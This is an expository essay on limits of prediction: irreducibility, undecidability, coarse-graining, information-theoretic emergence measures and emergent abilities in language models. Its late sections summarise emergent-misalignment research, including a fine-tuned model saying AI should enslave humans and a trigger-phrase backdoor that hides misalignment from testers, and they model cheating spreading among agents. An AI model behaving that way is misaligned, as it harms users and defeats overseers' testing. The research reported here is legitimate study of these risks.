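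*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes from Rule 110's universality that computing a cell in row N requires simulating every step in sequence. That is a stronger claim than the proofs support. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), a small machine that works by running Rule 110 takes on the order of *t*⁴ log² *t* steps to simulate *t* steps of another Turing machine. The small machine's running time grows as the square of the number of rows it computes, so Rule 110 itself needs on the order of *t*² log *t* rows. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems that can be solved within a given time limit can't be solved in substantially less time.

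Together, these facts imply that, ignoring logarithmic factors, no method can tell for every starting row whether Cook's string appears within T rows in much fewer than √T steps. Direct simulation updates about T² cells. For a million rows, the proven minimum is about a thousand steps, while simulation takes about a trillion.

The proofs rule out a formula that takes as little computation as the one for the glider's position, but they don't settle whether some method could be much faster than direct simulation. Wolfram's claim that irreducibility is common in nature also remains a conjecture, since the proofs concern specially built starting rows. Other rows can be easy to predict under Rule 110, such as a row of all 0s, which never changes.

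There may also be no general method for telling which systems are easy to predict. In *On the predictability of coupled automata*, Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991) studied groups of identical simple machines under one shared control rule. Each system is either easy or hard to predict, depending on whether relabelling the machines' states leaves the control rule unchanged, and no algorithm can check this property for every rule.

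Thorén and Gerlee worry that if irreducible systems can have no shortcuts, irreducibility might apply only to systems too disorderly to be interesting. Many complex systems have regularities at the level of the whole, and every such regularity is a shortcut. This is less of a problem if irreducibility is a property of questions about a system rather than of the system itself. In the Game of Life, for example, a formula gives the path of a lone glider, but nobody knows a formula for the final population of a large random pattern. Similarly, coarse-graining an irreducible system, which means describing it with fewer variables, sometimes gives a predictable description.

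With irreducibility, unlike sensitive dependence, someone with exact knowledge can still get the right answer, but it takes a lot of computation. Whether this matters depends on how fast their computer is compared with the system, and on how many runs they need. A computer a thousand times faster than the system can run a copy and finish first. But if 30 yes-or-no inputs are unknown, covering every possibility takes 2³⁰ runs, which is more than a billion.

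### Undecidable questions

Irreducibility concerns how much work it takes to find the state at a given time. Other questions have no time limit, such as whether a pattern will ever stop growing. For some classes of these questions, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

The original example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes Turing's proof that no program can do this correctly in every case. The proof starts by supposing that such a program exists. A second program could then take any program's text as input, use the first program to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and do the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. Given its own text, the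 second program would stop if it runs forever and run forever if it stops. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

A method called reduction extends this result to other questions about programs. If a program deletes no files and we add a final instruction to delete a particular file, the new program deletes that file if and only if the original program halts. An algorithm that could tell for every program whether it would ever delete the file would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. A person can still establish that some programs are safe without running them, such as those with no instruction that could delete a file or lead to one being deleted.

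The same method works on a physical system if somebody can build a Turing machine inside it. The builder encodes the machine and its data in the starting state, shows that the system's dynamics carry out the machine's steps, and chooses an event that happens if and only if the machine halts. In Rule 110, this event is the appearance of Cook's string, so no algorithm can determine for every starting row whether the string will ever appear.

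If the event happens, an observer who keeps running the system will eventually see it. But running the system can't show that the event will never happen, because even after a billion steps it might happen at the next one. No formula can give, for every starting state, a number of steps after which it is too late for the event to happen, because running the system for that many steps would then solve the halting problem.

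### Moore's particle

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, built a Turing machine out of the motion of a single particle. He started from a standard model of chaos in which a point's position corresponds to a string of digits infinite in both directions. Each step shifts the string by one place. Small errors grow because distant digits move towards the centre, where they matter most. Predicting *t* steps ahead takes about *t* digits of the starting position, but once those digits are known, prediction is trivial because it only requires looking up the right one. Moore called such a system chaotic but not complex.

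He then changed the system slightly. At each step, it first replaces a few digits near the centre according to a fixed table, then shifts the string left or right in a direction determined by those same digits. A Turing machine does the same with its tape. The steps correspond to stretching and squeezing regions of a plane, and a particle can carry them out by bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors. One region of the plane represents the machine's halted state. Whether the particle will ever enter that region is therefore undecidable, even for someone who knows its starting position exactly.

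Many other questions about the particle are undecidable, including whether its motion ever repeats and whether it is chaotic. Moore also found that nearby paths in these systems typically separate more slowly than exponentially, so undecidability doesn't require strong sensitivity to the starting state. The logistic map, by contrast, is highly sensitive to its starting state but has an exact formula.

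Moore illustrated how hard such questions can be with a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. In 1990, nobody knew whether it would halt, but Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem a few years later showed that it never does. Undecidability rules out a single method that works in all cases, but people can still find ways to solve some of them.

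According to Stephen Wolfram's historical notes on Wolfram Science, people had found undecidability in many kinds of systems by the 1960s, but most of the examples seemed too complicated to matter in practice. Quanta Magazine describes how physicists have since found undecidability in more familiar questions. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf published a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a quantum material has a spectral gap, meaning that disturbing it from its lowest energy state takes some minimum amount of energy. In 2021, Eva Miranda and her colleagues published a similar proof about whether an object floating in an idealised fluid will ever reach a given region. These proofs don't prevent physicists from calculating the gap of a specific material such as copper.

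### Undecidable properties of a whole

Moore's questions concern the path of one particle. In *More Really is Different* (2008), Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues applied the method to macroscopic properties to strengthen Anderson's argument that the laws of the parts don't give the behaviour of the whole. They regarded Anderson's examples as largely speculative.

The paper studies the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet. The lattice is a grid of spins, each either 0 or 1, that interact only with their nearest neighbours. These interactions determine the energy of every arrangement of spins, and the arrangement with the lowest energy is called the ground state. The lattices in the paper are infinite but periodic, so a finite description of one block gives the interactions everywhere.

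A rule such as Rule 110 produces one row of cells after another, and stacking these rows gives a two-dimensional picture of the rule's entire history, with time as one dimension. Gu and colleagues designed blocks of spins whose lowest-energy arrangements act like logic circuits, so that the spins on one edge of a block are the correct output for the spins on the opposite edge. When the blocks are joined, their overall lowest-energy arrangement, or ground state, contains the whole history. A magnetic field fixes the first row, which sets the starting state.

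Magnetisation is the proportion of spins in state 1. The lattice contains large "magnifier" blocks that become all 0s or all 1s according to the cell they copy, so its magnetisation reflects how many cells are live on average over the whole history. In a universal system, that average can depend on the result of a computation, so no algorithm can calculate the magnetisation for every lattice of this kind. The same holds for correlations between spins and for the number of different ground states.

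Gu and colleagues also argue that, for any fixed set of axioms, some lattice must have a magnetisation that the axioms can't establish. If the axioms could prove the correct magnetisation for every lattice, an algorithm could compute each one by searching through all possible proofs, but no algorithm can compute the magnetisation of every lattice. They conclude that even a complete theory of the fundamental laws might not explain all natural phenomena.

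This is a stronger result than Anderson's, but it isn't strong emergence. The lattice has no laws that apply only to the whole, and someone with a complete list of the spins could find the magnetisation by counting. But they couldn't, in general, calculate it from the interactions alone. The lattices are also specially designed. The paper acknowledges that many periodic Ising systems are solvable, and suggests only that undecidability may explain why some important ones have no known solution.

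### Infinite systems and finite ones

All of these undecidability results require something unlimited, such as an endless row, an infinite lattice or a position with infinitely many digits. A deterministic system with a finite number of possible states must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats. Lorenz noted this in 1963 about his computer, which stored each number with a fixed number of bits. Whether an event will ever happen in such a system is decidable, because one can run the system until it repeats and check whether the event has occurred.

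The procedure can still be useless in practice. A Life board of 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to finish. A single run usually starts repeating much sooner, but answering a question about every possible starting state may require checking them all. One gigabyte of computer memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits.

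Researchers disagree about how much undecidability matters for real systems. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine that the results are very profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore considers it "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Gu and colleagues defend their infinite lattices by pointing out that physicists use infinite models to understand real materials. For example, phase transitions, such as a heated magnet's sudden loss of magnetisation, strictly speaking occur only in infinite systems, as *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) explains.

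The comparison only partly supports Gu and colleagues. As a finite lattice grows, the change in its magnetisation becomes sharper and more like the jump in the infinite model, so the model is approximately true of a real magnet. Undecidability cannot be approximated in this way, because a finite system of any size is decidable. Finite systems can still be hard to predict, however. It is always possible to compute whether an event will happen within T steps, but for a universal system any general method needs a large amount of computation when T is large.

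It can also be undecidable which variables a predictor will need. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators distinguish systems whose path is unpredictable from systems whose relevant possibilities nobody can list beforehand, and they place biological evolution in the second group. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) examines this idea mathematically, treating a macroscopic description as a way of grouping microstates and ignoring the differences within each group. A system with four microstates allows 15 such groupings, and one with ten allows 115,975. One could therefore list every possible macroscopic description of a finite system and search for the ones that will matter, though Palessandro accepts that this may be hopeless in practice.

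Two models of infinite systems can have the same microstates and the same complete list of candidate variables, but differ in how far ahead one can predict which variables will be relevant. A variable is relevant if one needs it to predict a chosen quantity over a fixed period. In one model, the relevant variables keep changing, but the whole future pattern can be stated in advance. In the other, the dynamics carry out a universal computation. One can calculate which variables are relevant at any given time, but no algorithm can tell for every variable whether it will ever be relevant. Even with the complete list, there is therefore no general way to rule out the variables that never will be.

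The four obstacles compare as follows:

| Obstacle | Knowledge assumed | Question blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Missing interactions | Each component in isolation | What will the components do together? |
| Sensitive dependence | The components, their interactions and an approximate starting state | What exact state will the system be in beyond the horizon? |
| Computational irreducibility | The components, their interactions and the exact starting state | What will the state be at a given time, for much less work than running the system? |
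| Undecidability | The components, their interactions and the exact starting state of a system with no limit on its size or running time | Will a given event ever happen, answered by one method for every starting state? |

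## What can still be predicted, and how emergence is measured

The exact state of a complex system is the hardest thing to predict about it, but people often want to know something less exact. For example, a driver wants to know whether there will be a jam and doesn't need to know where each car will be.

We can predict a system's next macrostate exactly from its current one only if any two microstates that share the current macrostate also share the next. The number of live cells on a Life board fails this test. The glider and the R-pentomino both start with five live cells, but after one tick the glider still has five and the R-pentomino has six.

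### Coarse-graining an unpredictable rule

In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reported a search for macrostates that meet this condition exactly. They searched the 256 elementary rules, which include Rule 110 and other candidates for computational irreducibility. Each rule governs a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They described the full method two years later in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*:

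1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. For every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks, run the rule for N steps and record what the middle block becomes.
3. Choose a projection, which assigns a single coarse state, such as black or white, to each possible block.
4. Check whether arrangements that look the same after projection always produce middle blocks that look the same after projection. If they do, the coarse states follow a rule of their own. If they don't, try another projection or block size.

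If f is the original rule, g the coarse rule and P the projection, the requirement is that for every row x

P(fᴺ(x)) = g(P(x))

Running the original rule for N steps and then projecting must give the same result as projecting first and running the coarse rule once.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three of its cells were black. Here are three steps from a run of nine black cells, with the coarse states on the right:

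```
step 0   . . .   # # #   # # #   # # #   . . .      . # # # .
step 1   . . #   . # #   # # #   # # .   # . .
step 2   . # .   . . #   # # #   # . .   . # .
step 3   # . #   . # .   # # #   . # .   # . #      . . # . .
```

Three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, as one can check by trying the alternatives. A black block must therefore come from nine adjacent black cells, or three adjacent black blocks, three steps earlier. So under the coarse rule, a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This is Rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256. Long black runs lose one cell at each end at every step, so a run of 101 cells shrinks to three after 49 steps, whatever the rest of the row contains.

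This prediction leaves out almost everything that makes Rule 146 look random. The coarse rule treats seven of the eight possible blocks as white and can't distinguish between them. Replacing one of these seven with another can change the detailed pattern over an ever larger region, but it never changes the coarse pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the discarded information relevant because it affects what the original system does later. Other coarse-grainings discard only irrelevant information. With blocks of six cells, for example, Rule 146 has two pairs of blocks whose differences disappear within a few steps, so merging each pair leaves 62 block states instead of 64. A coarse version that discards only irrelevant information is as complex as the original, so a projection has to discard relevant information to turn a complex rule into a simple one.

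### How far the result goes

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. Many of the coarse versions are as complex as the originals, so finding one doesn't necessarily make a rule predictable.

Rule 110 matters most here because it was the only elementary rule that anyone had proved universal. It has a predictable coarse version, but a trivial one. Some blocks of five cells can appear only in the starting row, because Rule 110 never produces them. If one such block counts as black and every other block as white, the coarse row turns white after one step and stays white. This correctly predicts only that the block will never return.

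Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore looked for a better example and found one in a universal system with 14 cell states, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. The design left some entries in the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in by letting the cell keep its state. When cells are grouped in blocks of two, the system has a coarse version with four states in which nothing ever changes. This version correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure and ignores the more complicated activity around them. A simple and useful prediction about a system's large-scale structure is thus possible even when some questions about its details are undecidable.

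Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of up to seven cells. The number of two-colour projections grows rapidly with block size, reaching about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Their algorithm assigns colours to blocks one at a time and abandons a partial projection as soon as it breaks the requirement, so a laptop could cover every case. They found 56 new pairs of elementary rules in which one coarse-grains to the other, all with blocks of five or six cells. They found no coarse-graining for the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had been unable to coarse-grain, but nobody has proved that none exists.

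Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that larger blocks would eventually work for almost every rule. The rule table for blocks of seven cells has more than two million entries, but a short program can generate all of them from the original table of eight, so the large table has many regularities that a projection can use. In experiments with artificial rule tables, they found that the shorter the generating program was relative to the table, the more often a valid projection existed. This held even when they excluded the trivial kind of projection that works for Rule 110. These results support their conjecture but don't prove it. Even where a valid projection exists, the coarse description may not contain anything a particular observer wants to know, and the observer can choose only among the projections that the system allows.

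### Gas pressure and a magnet

Physicists relied on coarse descriptions long before anyone studied cellular automata. As *Prediction* (2010) points out, the path of a single air molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The pressure of the air is still easy to predict. For a thin gas that has settled down, it is

p = NkT/V

where N is the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature, V the volume and k a constant. At room temperature, roughly 3 × 10²³ molecules hit each square centimetre of wall every second. Because the hits are nearly independent, the irregularities cancel, and the total force varies by less than one part in a billion from one millisecond to the next.

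A magnet shows that a few variables can also predict a sudden change. In the simplest model, each atom points up or down and responds to the average direction of all the others. Let m be this average, which is 1 if every atom points up and −1 if every atom points down. It must satisfy

m = tanh(mT_c/T)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and T_c is the critical temperature. Above T_c, the only solution is zero, so the material is not magnetised. Just below it, at 99% of T_c, there are stable solutions at about 0.17 and −0.17. At 90% they are at about 0.53 and −0.53, and at half of T_c they are close to 1 and −1. This change from one kind of collective state to another is a phase transition. The equation predicts when the magnet will form and how strong it will be, but not whether it will point up or down. That depends on stray fields or on chance fluctuations among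 the atoms.

The model becomes inaccurate near the critical temperature, T_c. Real atoms respond mostly to their neighbours, and near T_c they form aligned patches of every size, so their deviations no longer cancel. The model predicts that magnetisation shrinks as the square root of the distance to T_c, but in many real magnets it shrinks roughly as the cube root. Coarse variables also fail when small deviations grow enough to affect the macrostate, as in weather forecasts made too far ahead.

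Butterfield notes that good variables are often few and autonomous, meaning that the equations for them contain no other variables. He adds that finding them can require imagination and luck. Pressure and magnetisation are now familiar, but the microscopic laws don't show that they are the quantities to track.

### Synergy and the exclusive-or

Other researchers have tried to measure how much of a system's behaviour comes from its components jointly. Their basic quantity is mutual information, I(X;Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

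Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are two independent fair bits and that Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing X₁ leaves two equally likely values for Y, so X₁ alone carries 0 bits of information about Y. The same is true of X₂. Together, X₁ and X₂ determine Y and carry 1 bit.

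Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a method that generalises this example. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Un₁ and Un₂) from only one of them, and synergistic information, or synergy (Syn), only from both together:

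- I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁
- I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂
- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

For the exclusive-or, the first two lines equal zero. If no part can be negative, Red, Un₁ and Un₂ are all zero, and the whole bit is synergy. If X₁, X₂ and Y were three copies of one bit, that bit would be entirely redundant.

Usually the answer is less clear, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Researchers have to choose a fourth equation, and a common choice sets Red equal to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). This can give strange results. Suppose Y is a list of two independent bits, X₁ and X₂. Each source carries 1 bit about the list and together they carry 2, so one would expect 2 unique bits and no synergy. The formula instead gives 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that researchers have proposed many alternatives, that some of the requirements behind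 them are incompatible, and that none is best in every case.

One proposal is to call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information, which its parts provide together but not separately, about outcomes that matter for its task. Behaviour that is emergent in this sense is not a sum of the parts' contributions, but it can still be predictable. For example, anyone who knows two bits can immediately work out their exclusive-or.

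A synergy score is also only a statistical description, so testing whether the synergy has any effect requires an intervention. Riedl and Rosas describe such a test on attention heads, small units in a language model that combine information from different positions in a text. Disabling the heads with the most synergy reduced performance on complex tasks more than disabling the heads with the most redundancy.

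### Causal emergence and its critics

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a measure of whether a macrostate can be a better guide to cause and effect than the microstate. Their measure, effective information, assumes that an experimenter sets the system to each of its n possible states equally often and observes the next state:

EI = I(X_t; X_{t+1}), with X_t set to each state with probability 1/n

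A system has causal emergence if a coarse description of it has a higher EI than the full description.

For example, suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it jumps at random to one of those three, and if it starts in the fourth, it stays there. The effective information is about 0.81 bits, because the random jumps make the next state partly unpredictable. Grouping the first three states into one macrostate and leaving the fourth as another raises the effective information to 1 bit, because each macrostate always leads to itself.

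This gain depends on how the experimenter chooses the starting states. If the two macrostates are set equally often, the system starts in its fourth state half of the time, compared with a quarter of the time when the four microstates are set equally often. If the microscopic experiment also starts there half of the time, it too yields 1 bit, and the coarse description loses its advantage. Ignoring detail can never add information about the same set of experiments. Defenders can reply that equal weighting is the fair choice at each scale, but the measured emergence then depends on that convention. In a 2025 revision, Hoel stopped looking for a single best scale and instead divided a system's causal workings among all its scales.

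Fernando Rosas and his colleagues took a different approach in 2020, based on synergy over time. For a macrostate V and components X₁ to X_n, their practical test calculates

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − [I(X₁,t; V_{t+1}) + … + I(X_n,t; V_{t+1})]

A positive Ψ means that the macrostate predicts its own future better than the separate contributions of its components combined. Suppose two bits change at random at every step, except that their exclusive-or stays the same. The exclusive-or predicts its own next value perfectly and neither bit alone predicts it, so Ψ is 1 bit.

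The subtraction counts shared information once for each component that holds it. If ten components all hold the same unchanging bit, and the macrostate is that bit, the formula gives 1 − 10 = −9. A highly redundant system can therefore score below zero even if it also has synergy, so a negative score doesn't show that emergence is absent.

The result also depends on which macrostate the researcher chooses. Riedl and Rosas report that in recent work, researchers train a program to find a macrostate with a high Ψ instead of choosing one beforehand. But they accept that theory doesn't determine what counts as a component, which outcome to study and over what period, or which measure of redundancy to use. They recommend that researchers justify these choices and test whether other choices give the same result.

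### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of AI agents playing a guessing game. Ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't communicate and didn't know each other's guesses or the group's size.

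Agents that all follow the same strategy usually fail at this game. Suppose the target is 137 and all ten agents keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. They each guess 25, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14, and get stuck between totals of 130 and 140 because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. To reach 137, some agents must guess differently from others, for example with seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13.

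Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended the midpoint strategy. In the persona condition, each agent also received a short invented biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, named after the ability to reason about what others think, agents received both a persona and an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and adjust to complement them.

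The study used three main measures. The first was the practical test above, with the group's error as the macrostate. The second took every pair of agents and measured the synergy in their current guesses about their joint next guesses. The third measured how much three agents together revealed about the group's next error. Riedl simplified each number to "high" or "low", because the games were short, and compared the scores with those from shuffled versions of the same records. In the table, a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect:

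| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical test, p-value | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information from three agents, p-value | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that groups in all three conditions showed emergence, but that only the theory-of-mind prompt produced groups with a stable shared direction. Agents developed more distinct and lasting roles when they had personas, and even more so when the theory-of-mind prompt was added. The choice of personas made no detectable difference.

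The third measure gives the clearest evidence that the prompt changed how the groups behaved. In the theory-of-mind groups, though, a third agent added almost no information beyond what the best pair provided, so the measure doesn't show complex three-way coordination. Riedl attributes this to agents receiving feedback only about the total, which leads each to align with the group as a whole rather than with particular agents.

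The evidence for synergy is weaker. On the practical test, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the positive finding rests on statistics that pool many groups. In the pair test, the target is a list of two agents' next guesses, like the list of two bits above, so two agents that ignored each other and kept repeating their own "high" or "low" guesses could score a full bit of synergy. Comparing the results with shuffled records removes this error only if the shuffling preserves each agent's own habits. One of Riedl's methods reorders short blocks of rounds, which also disrupts those habits.

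Riedl also used a stricter baseline, which subtracts what agents would do if they just followed the midpoint strategy. With this baseline and three categories of guess instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups showed significant pair synergy (p = 0.025). In the main analysis, those groups had shown it least often. Riedl reasonably interprets the stricter result as isolating real coordination, but the ranking of the three conditions therefore depends on the baseline.

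The prompts didn't significantly change how often groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014), which fits the idea that a team needs a common goal as well as different roles. A test of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by increasing synergy narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded in 51% to 75% of games, depending on the model and condition, and showed signs of emergence on at least some of the tests. Groups running on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in at most 14% of games and mainly swung between guessing too high and too low. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck in loops of reasoning about what the others might do, until Riedl told them to repeat their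 last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it more than once.

The study covers a single artificial task, and its test for synergy between pairs of agents misses any synergy that requires three or more. The study didn't test whether a group does better than one agent working alone. Riedl cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought, since it occurs in much simpler systems.

### Averages, thresholds and particular events

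Nobody has found an exact coarse-graining for a system of AI agents, so predictions about such a system have to come from repeated trials. How well this works depends on what is being predicted.

Average outcomes are the easiest to predict. Before the main experiment, Riedl ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 agents and found that each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. We can use this result to forecast how a new group will do in the same game without measuring emergence.

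An average over many agents is less reliable if they tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may. Suppose that the behaviour of each agent varies by σ and that any two agents have correlation ρ. The average of n agents then varies by

σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

The average of 1,000 independent agents has a standard deviation of about 0.03σ, where σ is the standard deviation for a single agent. If each pair of agents has a correlation of only 0.1, this rises to about 0.32σ, which is no better than the average of ten independent agents, and adding more agents barely reduces it.

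Researchers can look for thresholds by changing one condition at a time and watching for a sudden change in the system's overall behaviour, such as when a determined minority overturns a naming convention among agents. The three-agent measure in Riedl's study could help, because it detected a change in coordination that success rates didn't show. A threshold found this way may not hold for a different model, prompt or task.

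Particular events are the hardest to predict. If a harmful event never happens in 600 independent trials, its probability per trial could still be as high as about 0.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would happen about 500 times in 100,000 runs. This limit applies only to an event that someone thought to check for. An average or a synergy score may hardly change when one agent in one run deletes a file, so finding such an event requires the detailed records.

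## How emergent behaviour arises in AI agents

AI researchers use "emergent" both for abilities that appear in single language models as the models grow and for the behaviour of groups of agents. Groups fit the definition of emergent behaviour more easily, because their components are separate agents and anyone with the logs can read the messages they exchange.

### Abilities that appear with scale

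In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. One example was doing short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of these at every size below 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but at 13 billion the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. Extending the curve of the smaller models' scores would not have predicted either jump.

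Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common score, exact match, gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰:

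| Accuracy per token | Ten-token exact match |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per token rises by about a quarter from the first row to the last, while the exact-match score rises more than eightfold. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by counting the token changes needed to correct each answer, and found that the models improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, one of them exact match.

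Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility. The objection explains the jump, but the jump still matters to someone who needs the whole answer. An agent that must get 50 steps right in a row succeeds about 0.5% of the time at 90% accuracy per step, and about 61% of the time at 99%. This change will look sudden to people who track only whether such agents finish their tasks, but they can anticipate it by measuring accuracy on single steps.

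Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predict the next token instead of by size. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the score gave partial credit. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found another source of apparent jumps. They trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, runs that learned the task and runs that failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily have seen a sudden jump.

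Researchers can also predict some jumps by experiment. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task, which made the jump appear at a smaller model size. They could sometimes use the size of this shift to predict the jump for ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computation.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell object to how the word "emergence" is used for language models. They argue that in the study of complex systems, a claim of emergence requires showing that a few coarse variables can replace a detailed description of the components, as pressure replaces the paths of gas molecules, so a surprising score is not enough. They also distinguish systems whose complexity comes from simple parts, such as fluids, from systems that take in complexity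 from a rich environment. Language models belong to the second kind, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If a model can add after training on many sums, that ability may be an ordinary result of the training.

This criticism seems right about the word "emergent". Wei and colleagues' definition compares small models with large ones and doesn't mention components or their interaction. An ability could still be emergent in the stricter sense, but someone would have to look inside the model to show it.

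### Emergent misalignment

Researchers also call behaviour emergent when training produces it without anyone intending it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The misaligned answers included saying that AI should enslave humans and suggesting something dangerous to a bored user.

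Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so further training on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Nor did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code must have made the difference. In another experiment, the researchers included insecure code only in examples whose prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

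The "emergent" in "emergent misalignment" refers mainly to surprise. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, experts surveyed before publication did not expect the result. In later work, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. This came closer to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because one coarse variable accounted for much of a change that had looked like many unrelated ones.

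### How agents affect one another

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and manages its memory. Each component of a multi-agent system is therefore a model together with its harness. Two agents running on the same model can behave differently because their prompts or memories differ, and an agent's memory changes whenever another agent's output is added to it.

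In the simplest interaction, one agent's output becomes another's input. Perez, Kovač and colleagues studied this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), in which each model received a text, rewrote or continued it, and passed the result on. Over many steps, properties such as length and toxicity often drifted towards typical values. The drift was stronger with open-ended instructions than with narrow ones. A slight tendency that is hard to notice in one step can dominate the text by the end of a long chain.

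When a message reaches several agents at once, the number of readers can matter more than any agent's tendencies. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of cheating after it sees another agent cheat, and ten agents read each cheater's messages. Each cheater then produces 0.5 new cheaters on average, and one initial case leads to about two cases in total. With 30 readers, each cheater produces 1.5 new ones on average, and cheating can spread until few agents are left to copy it. The individual agents are the same in both settings, so a test that showed one agent a single cheater would give 5% in each.

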